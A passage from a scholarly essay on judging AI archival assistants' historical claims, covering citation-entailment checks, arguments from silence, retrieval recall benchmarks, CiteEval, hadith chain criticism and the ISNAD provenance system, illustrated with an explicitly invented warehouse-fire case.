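Gao, Wang and colleagues found that the models often reached conclusions without a complete chain of evidence, and that most could not tell how a term's meaning had changed between periods. The second weakness would matter for euphemisms and for words like *suffragium*.

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions. When a prompt called for professional standards, Claude's score doubled to 26.0 and the best model, Kimi K2, reached 36.1. DeepSeek-R1 also marked the answers, including its own. About 20 history professors and doctoral students answered questions as well, and the best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning. The models were much further behind historians with access to reference works at explaining terms and reporting facts. This suggests that missing knowledge held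 the models back at least as much as poor reasoning. Knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate in a historical inference, because the warrant is usually a piece of knowledge.

The Polish examination results that Trzoss and colleagues reported suggest that newer models may do better. That examination is closer to the warehouse case than the other tests are, because some of its questions supply documents and require a conclusion that the documents don't state. A fuller test would give a model a small file of unfamiliar records, some misleading, and have historians judge the warrants as well as the answers.

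Historical language poses another problem. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) warn in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* that models project modern categories onto the past. They found that a leading language model read seventeenth-century sources differently from historians who had read them carefully. The historians used context that the model did not have, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would have done with the same information.

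Johansen and colleagues also show that inferences can be right most of the time and still give a misleading overall figure. They took tax records for 3,271 people in Stockholm in 1920, hid each person's gender, and had a simple statistical program infer it from the name. The program was right 81 per cent of the time, but it mistook about a third of the women for men and hardly ever mistook men for women. These errors made the pay gap look smaller: women typically earned about 44 per cent as much as men according to the real records, but 49 per cent according to the program's guesses.

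The researchers then used the true gender of 326 randomly chosen people to estimate the program's bias and correct for it, which brought the figure back to about 44 per cent. An archive could use the same method when a model draws thousands of similar inferences, for example to count the labourers who died in accidents at the port. The correction would improve the total, but a reader who wanted to know whether a particular man died in the fire would still have to examine the evidence about him.

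## What missing and uncited documents do to a claim

Suppose someone asks an archival assistant whether the warehouse fire killed anyone, and it replies "No lives were lost", citing only the harbour master's letter. The sentence passes the entailment check because the letter supports it. But to judge whether a particular man died in the fire, the reader needs to know about the burial register, which is in the same archive and which the answer doesn't mention.

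### The requirement of total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that anyone deciding how strongly to believe a claim must use all the relevant evidence available. He called this the requirement of total evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* cites his 1950 statement of it and describes the evidence as whatever is available to a scientist or her scientific community at the time. By that standard, it is not enough to consider only the passages in a model's prompt.

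The requirement matters because a claim's probability can change with the evidence considered. With the invented figures used earlier, the probability that nobody died is 0.86 given the letter alone and 0.17 given the letter and the register. Both calculations are correct, but a historian who has both documents should use 0.17.

If the letter strictly entails "No lives were lost", then the letter combined with any other documents also entails it, because adding a premise never undoes an entailment. But if the letter only makes the claim probable, another document can make it improbable.

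ALCE's citation scores even give a developer a reason to leave the register out. Suppose the assistant cites both the letter and the register for "No lives were lost". If the classifier finds that the two texts together entail the sentence, the register counts as irrelevant, because the letter entails the sentence alone and the register does not. Citation precision for that sentence then falls from 1 to 1/2. If adding the register means the classifier no longer finds entailment, the sentence scores 0 on both citation recall and precision. The assistant could avoid the penalty by reporting the denial and the burials in separate sentences, each with its own citation, but it would score no higher than if it had left the register out. CiteEval, which considers everything a system retrieved, could detect the omission only if the search had returned the register.

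### The argument from silence

An omission from a document can also be evidence. The *Gazette*'s report of the fire mentions no deaths, though a local newspaper might be expected to. On the earlier figures, the letter and the register together give odds of about 4.7 to 1 that the labourers died in the fire. If the *Gazette* would have reported three deaths with a probability of 0.6, its silence is 0.4 times as likely if the labourers died as it is if nobody died. This lowers the odds to about 1.9 to 1, and the probability that they died from 0.83 to 0.65. But the *Gazette* relied on the harbour master. If he gave its reporter the same denial he gave in the letter, the newspaper's silence adds very little, because both come from him.

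Historians use the term "argument from silence" for inferring that an event didn't happen because there is no record of it. Langlois and Seignobos thought this was usually invalid, because people don't record most events and most records are later lost. They noted that earthquakes and whale strandings happen more often than they are recorded. They also warned that a lack of complaints from peasants doesn't show that they were content, since officials could suppress complaints.

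They accepted the argument in two situations. The first was when an author set out to list everything of a certain kind and knew the subject well enough to do it. For example, a province missing from a complete official list of Roman provinces probably didn't exist. The second was when the fact would have been so important to the author that he could hardly have left it out. They argued that if the Frankish people had held regular assemblies, Gregory of Tours could not have described the Frankish kings as he did.

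Later philosophers tried to make the argument more precise. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains that John Lange looked for a strictly deductive version in 1966 and concluded that historians need a probabilistic one. Lange doubted that anyone could measure the probabilities, because a historical event may be the only one of its kind, and thought historians would have to rely on their own estimates. In 2014 Timothy McGrew proposed three questions to guide those estimates. If the event happened:

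- How probable is it that the author would have noticed it?
- If he noticed it, how probable is it that he would have recorded it?
- If he recorded it, how probable is it that the record would have survived and that historians would know of it?

Multiplying the three answers gives p, roughly the probability that we would have a record if the event had happened. Suppose the chances that it happened are even, and that we would certainly have no record if it didn't. By Bayes' theorem, finding no record then gives

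P(it did not happen | no record) = 1 / (2 − p)

If each of the three answers is 0.9, p is 0.73 and the probability that the event didn't happen rises from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, it rises only to 0.59, so the argument is weak even though each step is fairly likely.

The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own work is lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who had read it and reported no reference to them. J. B. Lightfoot objected that this argument depended on two silences, since Papias might have known the Gospels without mentioning them, and Eusebius might have left out a mention that Papias did make. Milstead therefore asks the three questions about each man. If all six answers are 0.95, the probability that Papias didn't know the Gospels still rises from 0.5 to 0.79, but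 if all six are 0.6, it rises only to 0.51.

### "No newspaper blamed the owners"

The assistant cited the *Gazette* and the *Courier* for this sentence. For a claim about what newspapers printed, the first two of Timothy McGrew's questions are already settled, because a newspaper could only blame the owners by printing the accusation. The difficulty is knowing whether the issue survived, whether anyone digitised it and whether the search would have found it. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from a 50% chance that some newspaper blamed the owners.

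| Search | Issue survives | Issue is in the collection | Search finds the article | All three | Probability that no newspaper blamed the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, one title in five digitised | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Assistant, all surviving issues digitised | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Historian who reads every surviving issue | 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

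In the first row, finding nothing is hardly evidence. Even 0.8 may be too high for the search, since an accusation could have appeared weeks later in an inquest report that barely described the fire. The two newspapers the assistant found also count as only one silence, because the *Courier*'s reprint left out whatever the *Gazette* did.

Readers might go further and conclude that the owners were not at fault. All three questions apply to that conclusion too. An editor might not have known who was responsible, or might have kept quiet because the owners bought advertising.

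The entailment check correctly rejects the assistant's sentence, but it would probably also reject it if a historian had read and cited every newspaper of the time, because no article shows that other articles don't exist. The evidence for an absence is the search itself, including which newspapers somebody read, for which dates and how thoroughly.

### How archives come to have gaps

Much of what a search can find depends on choices people made long before it. Trouillot (2015), in *Silencing the past*, distinguishes four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts for a narrative, and when they later decide what was significant. He argues that different silences need different remedies. In one chapter, he recovers the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution, using evidence already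 in the records he studied. In another, he examines why Western historians neglected the revolution as a whole, comparing what they wrote with what people at the time could imagine rather than presenting new facts. A better search engine might have helped him recover the colonel's story, but not explain why historians neglected the revolution.

In the warehouse case, some gaps could exist because nobody made a record. The harbour master had to write letters as part of his job, but the labourers' widows may have told their neighbours what happened without anybody writing it down. Other gaps could exist because people didn't keep the records they had. The port office may have filed its correspondence for decades, while the owners' firm may have thrown its papers away when it closed.

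A vague catalogue description can hide a surviving record. If an archivist listed a bundle of witness statements about a fire as "miscellaneous papers, 1847", a catalogue search for the fire would miss it. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) lists incomplete descriptions as one cause of bias in searches of colonial photographs, where a program may have little other text to match. It also notes that some kinds of bias still have no remedy, or no suitable data for testing one.

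It is easier to measure how much has been digitised when a list of the originals survives. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) compared the British Newspaper Archive with *Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for publishers and advertisers, first published in 1846, that recorded each newspaper's price and declared politics. Although the digital collection contained nearly 150 billion words in 2021, the researchers estimate that it covered only about 20 per cent of the titles once printed, with the share falling almost continuously for newspapers published after about 1860.

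Compared with the directory, the digital collection over-represented Liberal titles by about 10 percentage points for almost the whole period, and under-represented neutral and independent titles, generally by around 5 points. Early digitisation projects had favoured openly political newspapers, and later ones partly corrected this. The comparison counts titles, not issues, and the directory itself omitted some newspapers, including several suffragette papers.

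Scanning every surviving newspaper would not remove the bias of the press itself. Beelen and colleagues point out that Victorian newspapers had strong commercial reasons to reflect the views of the propertied classes, and that few addressed working-class readers. So even if no newspaper blamed the warehouse's owners, the reason could be that nobody in the port published one that would have.

### How often something happened, and when it changed

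A few retrieved passages are also a poor basis for claims about frequency. Supporting the claim "Fatal accidents were common at the port" requires a count of accidents and something to compare it with, such as the number of people at work. Archibot keeps at most eight documents. If it searches for fatal accidents, all eight could be reports of fatal accidents whether the archive holds eight such reports or 800.

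A claim that accidents became more common needs comparable counts from two periods. If a search returns seven reports from the 1860s and one from the 1840s, there may have been more accidents in the 1860s, or more newspapers, or the query may have used words that were more common by then. An entailment check could still accept the claim based only on one editor's complaint in 1863 that accidents were on the rise.

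Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched *Der Spiegel* for coverage of computers, using words typical of each decade, and examined the 50 closest passages. The search with 1970s words, such as *Computer* and *EDV* (electronic data processing), found nothing from the 1950s, when writers had used terms like *Elektronenhirn* ("electronic brain"). Of its results, 72 per cent came from the 1970s. With words from the 1950s, 48 per cent came from the 1950s, twice that decade's share of the collection. Someone who searched only with the later terms could easily conclude that the magazine had ignored computers in the 1950s.

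Combining the words of all three decades only partly solved the problem. The results by decade roughly matched the collection, but the earliest discussion of computers was still hard to find, as the years 1950 to 1954 supplied only 4.2 per cent of the results, compared with 10.9 per cent of the collection.

HistoRAG, the researchers' system, deals with this by dividing the period into time windows. For example, it can split 30 years into six five-year windows and retrieve 20 passages from each. This also prevents a few years of intense coverage from crowding out the rest, but the passages match the search less closely. The articles that the windows added had an average similarity of 0.703, compared with 0.753 for those they displaced.

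Time windows make it easier to compare how people wrote about computers in different years. They can't show how much people wrote, since each window returns 20 passages whether the magazine published 30 relevant articles in those years or 3,000. To claim that interest grew, a historian would have to count articles across the whole collection.

### Choosing documents before interpreting them

A document that matches a search less closely may still be more useful. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 120 passages from readers' letters on how much they revealed about hopes and fears of automation, using criteria written by a historian. The model had to give its reasons before its grade. One passage from 1956, about older workers losing their jobs to automatic machinery, received 9 out of 10 despite having one of the lowest similarity scores. It used *Rationalisierung* ("rationalisation"),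 while the search used "computerisation" and "automation".

The weak correlation between similarity and graded relevance probably understates how closely the two are related. The search had already selected passages on the right subject, so the similarity scores all fell between 0.733 and 0.808, and 87.5 per cent of the grades were 8 or higher. Correlations tend to be low when both measures vary so little.

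The test of two search methods is more worrying. A keyword search found 163 readers' letters on computing, and a search by meaning, limited to 150 passages, found 134. Only 21 letters appeared in both sets. Of the letters that the keyword search missed, Gemini graded 26 as clearly relevant. Preliminary grading suggested that most of the 142 letters that only the keyword search found were also highly relevant. An assistant using either method alone could have accurately cited every letter it found and still overlooked much of the evidence.

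HistoRAG pauses between search and interpretation, when the historian can accept, reject or flag passages and may notice that a period or a group of people is missing. For one set of letters, the system automatically kept those that a model graded 7 or higher and discarded those graded 2 or lower, and the historian reviewed the rest. Four models ranked 30 letters in nearly the same order, but their grades differed so much that the same cut-off would have selected different letters depending on which model graded them.

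Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann treat the model's interpretations, which they call *Zwischentexte* ("intermediate texts"), as proposals for a historian to test rather than findings. From 65 letters, several models generated the hypothesis that the public mood towards automation changed in 1964, before the late-1970s anxiety historians usually describe. In one of the cited letters, the writer complained that *Der Spiegel*'s coverage was practically creating panic. The researchers found the original and confirmed the quotation, but in the full letter the writer also criticised the magazine for contradicting itself.

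An accurate quotation from 1964 can't show that the mood changed that year without similar letters from before and after for comparison. Several of the letters responded to a 1964 cover story on automation, so they may reflect the magazine's choice of subject more than a change among its readers. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann do not settle the date. They also haven't yet studied whether practising historians find the pause useful.

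### Measuring what a search misses

An argument from silence needs an estimate of how often the search would miss a relevant document. Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026), in *TRACE*, provide such an estimate for 1,752 questions about France in 1887. Their collection contains 3,386 documents from parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers, and each question has a list of the documents needed to answer it. They score a system by recall at ten, the share of listed documents that appear among its first ten results.

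Their system, TRACE, breaks a question into smaller ones and assigns each to one part of the collection. It then searches by keyword, meaning and date. A language model reads the passages found and gives each of them one of three verdicts:

- **Accept.** The passage helps answer the question. The model records its reason in no more than 120 characters.
- **Reject.** The passage is off the subject. TRACE drops it but can still return other parts of the same document.
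- **Hold.** The passage may be relevant. The model reconsiders it at the end, together with everything it has accepted.

The option to hold a passage suits historical research, because reading one document can make clear why another matters. A burial entry that doesn't mention a fire might look irrelevant until a wage book shows where the dead man worked. In the tests, though, the option raised overall recall only from 85.1 to 85.6 per cent, and recall on questions that compare sources fell slightly.

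The table shows the recall at ten of TRACE and two simpler methods, in per cent.

| Method | Questions needing one document | Questions comparing sources | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 77.4 | 18.0 | 64.3 |
| Search by meaning | 87.9 | 30.2 | 73.4 |
| TRACE | 89.3 | 67.4 | 85.6 |

Search by meaning does almost as well as TRACE when one document is enough to answer a question. When the answer requires comparing documents, search by meaning misses about 70 per cent of them and TRACE misses about a third. A reliable answer about the deaths in the warehouse fire requires such a comparison, between a letter and a register.

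Bian and colleagues also identified why TRACE missed each document. TRACE never retrieved 36.5 per cent of the missed documents. It retrieved another 36.8 per cent but rejected them, held 9.3 per cent without ever accepting them, and accepted 17.4 per cent but ranked them below tenth place. Improving the search alone would therefore leave most of the misses unresolved. The researchers plan to let historians inspect held documents before TRACE discards them, which might recover some of the missed documents.

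Recall can roughly estimate the probability that a search will find a relevant document in the collection. If there is an even chance that such a document exists and recall is 0.856, an empty result raises the probability that none exists from 0.5 to 0.87. With a recall of 0.302, which search by meaning achieved on comparisons, the probability rises only to 0.59. Both recall figures apply only to this collection, which has two newspapers from a single year. The benchmark also lists documents for every question, so it doesn't test whether TRACE can detect when the collection has no answer.

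### No historian sees everything either

Historians can't meet the requirement of total evidence if it means reading every relevant document. Langlois and Seignobos point out in the conclusion of their manual that chance determines which documents survive, and that the stock can shrink but never grow. A program may come closer to the ideal than a person, since it can search every article in thirty years of *Der Spiegel*, which nobody could read closely for one question. Historians' usual tools have biases too. In Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's tests, more than 61 per cent of the articles found by keyword came from the 1970s.

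The objection works against a demand for all the evidence that ever existed, but Carnap's requirement covers only available evidence. Nobody has to account for letters that the warehouse's owners burned. The assistant does have to account for the burial register, because the register is in the archive it searches.

Still, a historian can't open every box and has to decide when to stop. A sensible rule is to consider how much another document could change the conclusion and how hard it would be to find. A third newspaper that reprinted the *Gazette* would change nothing. The register would reverse the conclusion, and a historian would think of looking there because deaths usually lead to burials. An assistant that searches only for passages resembling the question could miss the register because the entries don't mention a fire.

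Historians can also limit a claim to what they have read. Someone who had seen only two newspaper reports could write, "Neither the *Gazette*'s report nor the *Courier*'s blames the owners." The assistant had the same two reports, which would have supported that sentence.

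## What a fuller check of a citation would record

A passed entailment check doesn't show whether anybody considered where the document came from, who wrote it or what else the archive holds. Two recent proposals would record more. CiteEval, from 2025, evaluates a citation against everything the search returned. ISNAD, from July 2026, adapts a method that medieval Muslim scholars developed to judge reports about Muhammad.

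### Scoring a citation against everything retrieved

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, criticize the usual checks for comparing a sentence only with the passages it cites. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the sentence, so the citation gets a full score even if the search also returned a physics book. They also argue that a source that partly supports a sentence should get some credit if the search found nothing better.

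CiteEval notes that some sentences need no citation, such as one that repeats the user's question or does arithmetic on figures given earlier in the answer, and leaves them out of the score. It also leaves out sentences that come entirely from the model's memory, since no retrieved passage could support them. This is a serious gap for an archive, because an invented sentence about the fire could leave the score unchanged.

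The researchers showed human raters a question, up to ten retrieved passages and an answer. For each sentence that drew on the passages, the raters listed the changes they would make to its citations. They could remove a citation because it was misleading, redundant or worse than another available source. They could add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weaker source or make the sentence more credible. They then rated the original citations from 1 to 5.

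In the automatic version, GPT-4o goes through the same steps and gives a rating. A formula calculates a second rating from the changes that GPT-4o proposed:

rating = b + Σ d_k × (n_k / n)

Here n_k / n is the share of the changes that are of type k, counting "keep" as a type. The researchers estimated b and the weights d_k from human ratings, so that a missing source could carry a larger penalty than a redundant one. CiteEval combines the two ratings.

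The table shows how closely four checks matched the human ratings, with a correlation of 1 being a perfect match. AutoAIS uses an inference classifier, and the other three use GPT-4o. LQAC is a newer method related to AutoAIS.

| Check | Single sentences | Single sentences, cited ones only | Whole answers | Whole answers, cited sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS (recall) | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
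| AttrScore (strict) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| LQAC (recall) | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| CiteEval | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

CiteEval did best throughout, but the comparison favours it because GPT-4o received much the same guidelines as the raters, while the older checks measure something narrower. On single sentences, its lead over AttrScore nearly disappears when only cited sentences are counted, so much of that lead seems to come from recognising which uncited sentences needed a citation.

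CiteEval would still miss most of what a historian wants to know about the warehouse fire. The raters and the model see only passages, so they wouldn't know that the archive describes the letter as a copy. Someone could add the *Gazette* and the *Courier* to make the tar store sentence "more credible", although both repeat the harbour master's account. And none of the six reasons for changing a citation covers a document that contradicts the sentence. Even if the search returned the burial register, a rater would have no listed reason to add it to "No lives were lost".

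### Hadith criticism

Hadith are reports of what Muhammad said or did. *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism* (Brown, 2021) describes how forgeries multiplied as the people who had known him died. Both sides in a civil war invented sayings in their own favour, and some devout preachers invented them to improve their listeners' morals. By the middle of the eighth century, Sunni critics had developed a three-step method of demanding a source, judging its reliability and looking for corroboration.

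The source was an *isnad*, a chain of names listing everyone who had passed the report on. A chain alone was a weak safeguard, because people forged those too. One man invented a notebook of sayings in praise of reason, and three others in turn gave the sayings new chains, so a reader could find four sets of chains for the same forgeries.

Critics graded each transmitter. They collected the reports he attributed to a teacher and checked whether the teacher's other students had passed on the same ones. Accuracy mattered much more than good conduct. Ibn Ulayya was once too drunk to get home on his own, but critics accepted his reports because he transmitted them reliably. They still excluded known forgers, however good their memories. A tenth-century list has eight grades. Reports from people in the top grade could serve as proof on their own, those from "weak" transmitters could only support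 other reports, and those from liars could not be used.

Raja (2026) explains in *Grading the Narrators* that a chain receives the grade of its weakest member and that a gap in the chain lowers the grade. Independent chains can raise it. For a single chain, the weakest member's grade is an upper limit. If four people each have a 0.9 probability of passing on a report correctly, and their errors are independent, the probability that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

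The ninth-century critic al-Bukhari used this method to challenge a legal report that whoever bears the risk of a purchase keeps its profits. Christopher Melchert describes al-Bukhari's objections in a chapter of *Islam at 250* (Sijpesteijn and Adang, 2020). One transmitter had no other known reports, so nobody could test his reliability. Al-Bukhari distrusted the man behind one corroborating version and didn't recognise another. Somebody had produced a third during a debate, when there was a temptation to invent support. In a different case, al-Bukhari dismissed a corroborating report because he thought its transmitter had taken it from the man it seemed to confirm. The *Courier*'s reprint of the *Gazette* presents the same problem.

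Critics could also reject a report because of its content, even if its chain looked sound. Some schools gave content priority and rejected any report that contradicted the Qur'an. Brown argues in *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism* that early hadith critics judged texts as well as chains, although Western scholars have generally thought they looked only at chains. In his account, the critics presented their objections to a text as criticism of its chain to protect themselves from rationalist opponents.

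### Are the chains themselves genuine?

Many modern historians have doubted the chains. When the chains for different versions of a report meet at one person, historians call him the common link. According to *The common link theory in hadith*, Joseph Schacht thought this person had created the report and made up the earlier names. G. H. A. Juynboll developed the analysis of chains much further and also tended to treat the common link as the report's author.

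In *Methods of Dating Muslim Traditions*, Motzki (2001) replies that Schacht relied on a dangerous argument from silence. A report's absence from early collections proves little, because so few early sources survive. Motzki also thinks the assumptions behind Juynboll's reading hardly withstand criticism. For example, a common link might be the first scholar to collect a report and teach it systematically.

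Motzki's own method compares the chains with the texts. If all the versions passing through one student share a phrase that the other versions lack, the chains probably record real transmission, because someone who made up names would be unlikely to match them to differences in wording. This can help date a report, but even a securely dated report can be false. According to *First Century Sources for the Life of Muhammad*, Stephen Shoemaker accepts that the method traces some traditions to al-Zuhri, who died in 742. But he finds the step back to al-Zuhri's teacher generally unconvincing because too few chains support it.

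The dispute matters for any system that stores provenance, because a false catalogue entry can mislead a reader as badly as a forged letter. An archive should therefore record who wrote each description and what evidence they relied on.

### Chains of AI agents

Raja's system, ISNAD, treats every source, program, model version and person that handles a claim as a narrator. It grades narrators separately for each subject, and a new version of a model starts without a grade. A second program compares the claim with what the collection already contains. The two results determine what happens to the claim:

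| Chain | Content consistent | Content contradicted | Content unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all narrators reliable | Release | Send to a person | Release with a caveat |
| Complete, some narrators ungraded or middling | Release with a caveat | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| Incomplete, or with a weak narrator | Hold and seek another chain | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| With a rejected narrator | Reject | Reject | Reject |

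If nobody knows who copied the harbour master's letter, its chain is incomplete. The burial register conflicts with the letter's claim that "No lives were lost", so ISNAD would quarantine that claim. This would stop an assistant from repeating it as fact, but a historian would still want to see the letter.

Raja tested ISNAD on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, using four simulated narrators that damaged between 1 and 18 per cent of the claims they handled, for example by changing a digit or dropping a "not". Among the 14,001 claims set aside for evaluation, ISNAD quarantined all 4,057 that had passed through a rejected narrator. The program followed its rule, but the rule is wasteful. The rejected narrator damaged only 15 per cent of its claims, so at the damage rates set in the simulation, roughly 70 per cent or more of the quarantined claims were sound.

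Raja reports several failures. In one, audits led ISNAD to suitable grades for three narrators but missed the worst, because that narrator had handled too few of the audited claims in any one subject. An archive could similarly miss an unreliable copyist whose work appears in only a few files.

The main comparison was inconclusive. ISNAD released at most 4.8 per cent of the claims, none of them damaged. The rival system could release between 20 and 90 per cent, and about 15 or 16 per cent of those were damaged. Raja therefore had no common release level at which to compare the two. The comparison was also weak because the rival relied on confidence scores that software had assigned before the damage occurred. ISNAD released so little mainly because its content checker, which counted shared words, marked most claims unverifiable. In separate runs, a more lenient rule for lowering grades raised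 the share released from 7.1 to 10 per cent, but the number of correctly graded narrators fell from two to none.

In tests of corroboration, ISNAD raised the grade of a weak chain in all 603 pairs of matching sentences from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and correctly left the grade unchanged in eight control cases. But Raja notes that people often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones. ISNAD may therefore have counted many rewritten copies as independent support.

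### Six verdicts on the warehouse answer

Hadith critics judged the people in a chain of transmission separately from the text, and CiteEval looks beyond the cited passage. Combining these ideas with the historian's questions gives six verdicts, which the table applies to the assistant's four sentences.

| Verdict | The fire began in the tar store. | Three contemporary documents report this origin. | Three labourers died in the fire. | No newspaper blamed the owners. |
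|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the text says | Letter names the tar store | All three name the tar store | Three deaths by accident at the quay, no mention of a fire | Neither report blames them |
| Origin | Copy of 1890, original lost | One late copy, two newspapers of the time | No known reason for doubt | No known reason for doubt |
| Credibility | Harbour master may have had an interest | Depends on the harbour master | Good for names and dates, cause of death probably second-hand | Good for what these two papers printed |
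| Independence | One informant | One informant, not three | Apparently separate from the letter | One silence, not two |
| Inferential step | From his word to the fact | From three documents to three informants: fails | From dates, place and occupation to the fire: probable | From two reports to all newspapers: fails |
| Contrary or missing evidence | Nobody has looked for an insurer's file | Nobody has looked for an insurer's file | Letter denies any deaths, rest of register unread | Other papers and later issues unread |
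| **Overall** | Plausible | Misleading | Probable | Unsupported |
| **Entailment check** | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Under the single score, the claim that the labourers died in the fire fails, as does the sweeping claim about newspapers. Yet the claim about the labourers is somewhat better supported than the claim that the fire began in the tar store, which passes. On the invented figures used earlier, their probabilities are 0.83 and 0.75 respectively.

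A historian might rewrite the answer like this:

> The harbour master blamed the tar store, in a letter known only from an 1890 copy [letter]. The *Gazette* reported this on his word, and the *Courier* reprinted the *Gazette*'s report [Gazette, Courier]. Three labourers probably died in the fire, although the harbour master denied any deaths [register, letter]. Neither newspaper report blames the owners [Gazette, Courier].

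A check given only the documents' texts would probably accept just the last sentence. The letter's text doesn't mention the copy, the *Courier* doesn't name its source, and the register doesn't mention a fire. Citation recall would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, although the new answer is better. If the check were also given an archivist's notes about the copy and the reprint, it could accept the first two sentences as well, and recall would rise to 75 per cent.

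### The cost of judgment

Expert time is the most obvious cost. Xu, Qi and colleagues paid $31.50 per answer for three people to rate its citations. At that price, checking 1,000 answers a day would cost $31,500. Those raters also didn't have to trace the history of a letter, which would take more time.

Once an archivist has recorded that the letter is a copy, or that the *Courier* reprinted the *Gazette*, the archive can reuse the note for every later answer. But credibility, the inference from source to claim, and the missing evidence depend on the particular claim, so somebody has to consider them each time.

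Experts also disagree. Al-Tirmidhi knew his teacher al-Bukhari's objections to the report about profits but still called it good and sound, noting that scholars followed it in practice. Critics were also divided over Ibn Ishaq, who wrote a famous biography of Muhammad. Malik considered him highly unreliable, while Shu'ba thought him impeccable. According to Brown, later scholars generally gave criticism more weight than approval if the critic gave a reason, but discounted criticism between personal enemies, such as Malik and Ibn Ishaq.

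They could do this only because they knew who had made each judgment. Each human rating in CiteEval is the average of three people's scores. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.774), but an average can hide a dispute. Ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, a score neither person chose. For a contested document, an archive should keep each opinion separately, with the name and reasons of whoever gave it.

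A language model could fill in all six verdicts within seconds, and the result would look like research. Asking for reasons can help, since GPT-4o's ratings were closer to people's when it first listed changes to the citations. But this doesn't show that the stated reasons determined the ratings. Zhang and colleagues also found that some models don't use information they have about a source. People can give misleading reasons too, as Brown thinks the early hadith critics did.

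A developer can test whether the reasons given for a verdict depend on the facts by changing the facts. If the letter's author becomes an inspector who called the roll and had nothing to hide, the verdict on credibility should change. If its wording stays nearly the same, the verdict is worthless. Each verdict should also point to a record that supports it, and "unknown" should be an acceptable entry. ISNAD's results show the drawback of this caution, since a system that withholds every uncertain claim may answer very few questions.

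### What a machine can check now

Machines are most useful for the first verdict, which is about what the text says. Large models agree closely with human raters on short answers but less closely on specialist questions, so a person should still read the document when a sentence is contested or important.

To check a document's origin, a program can compare the answer with the archive's description and flag a sentence that presents a late copy as an original. If the description doesn't say that the document is a copy, a person has to examine it.

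To check whether sources are independent, software can look for matching passages and shared mistakes. It would probably detect the *Courier*'s reprint of the *Gazette*, but a person may have to trace differently worded reports to the same informant.

A person is most needed to check credibility and the inferential step. Some current models use a source's track record when they have one, but a track record doesn't establish whether the harbour master had a reason to lie. A model can propose a warrant for linking the burials to the fire, but someone who knows the port's records has to judge whether it holds there, because no test has yet shown that models can do this reliably with unfamiliar archives.

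A program can search for contrary evidence much faster than a person can, and an archive can measure how much the search misses, as Bian and colleagues did for TRACE. A program can also flag apparent contradictions, but a person has to interpret them. An earlier prototype of Raja's system flagged 19 in physics textbooks, and in every case both statements were true, but under different conditions. In one pair, one statement gave the formula for the momentum of an ordinary object and the other gave the formula for a particle of light. The harbour master's denial and the burial register could also both be true, if he was counting only the port's employees.
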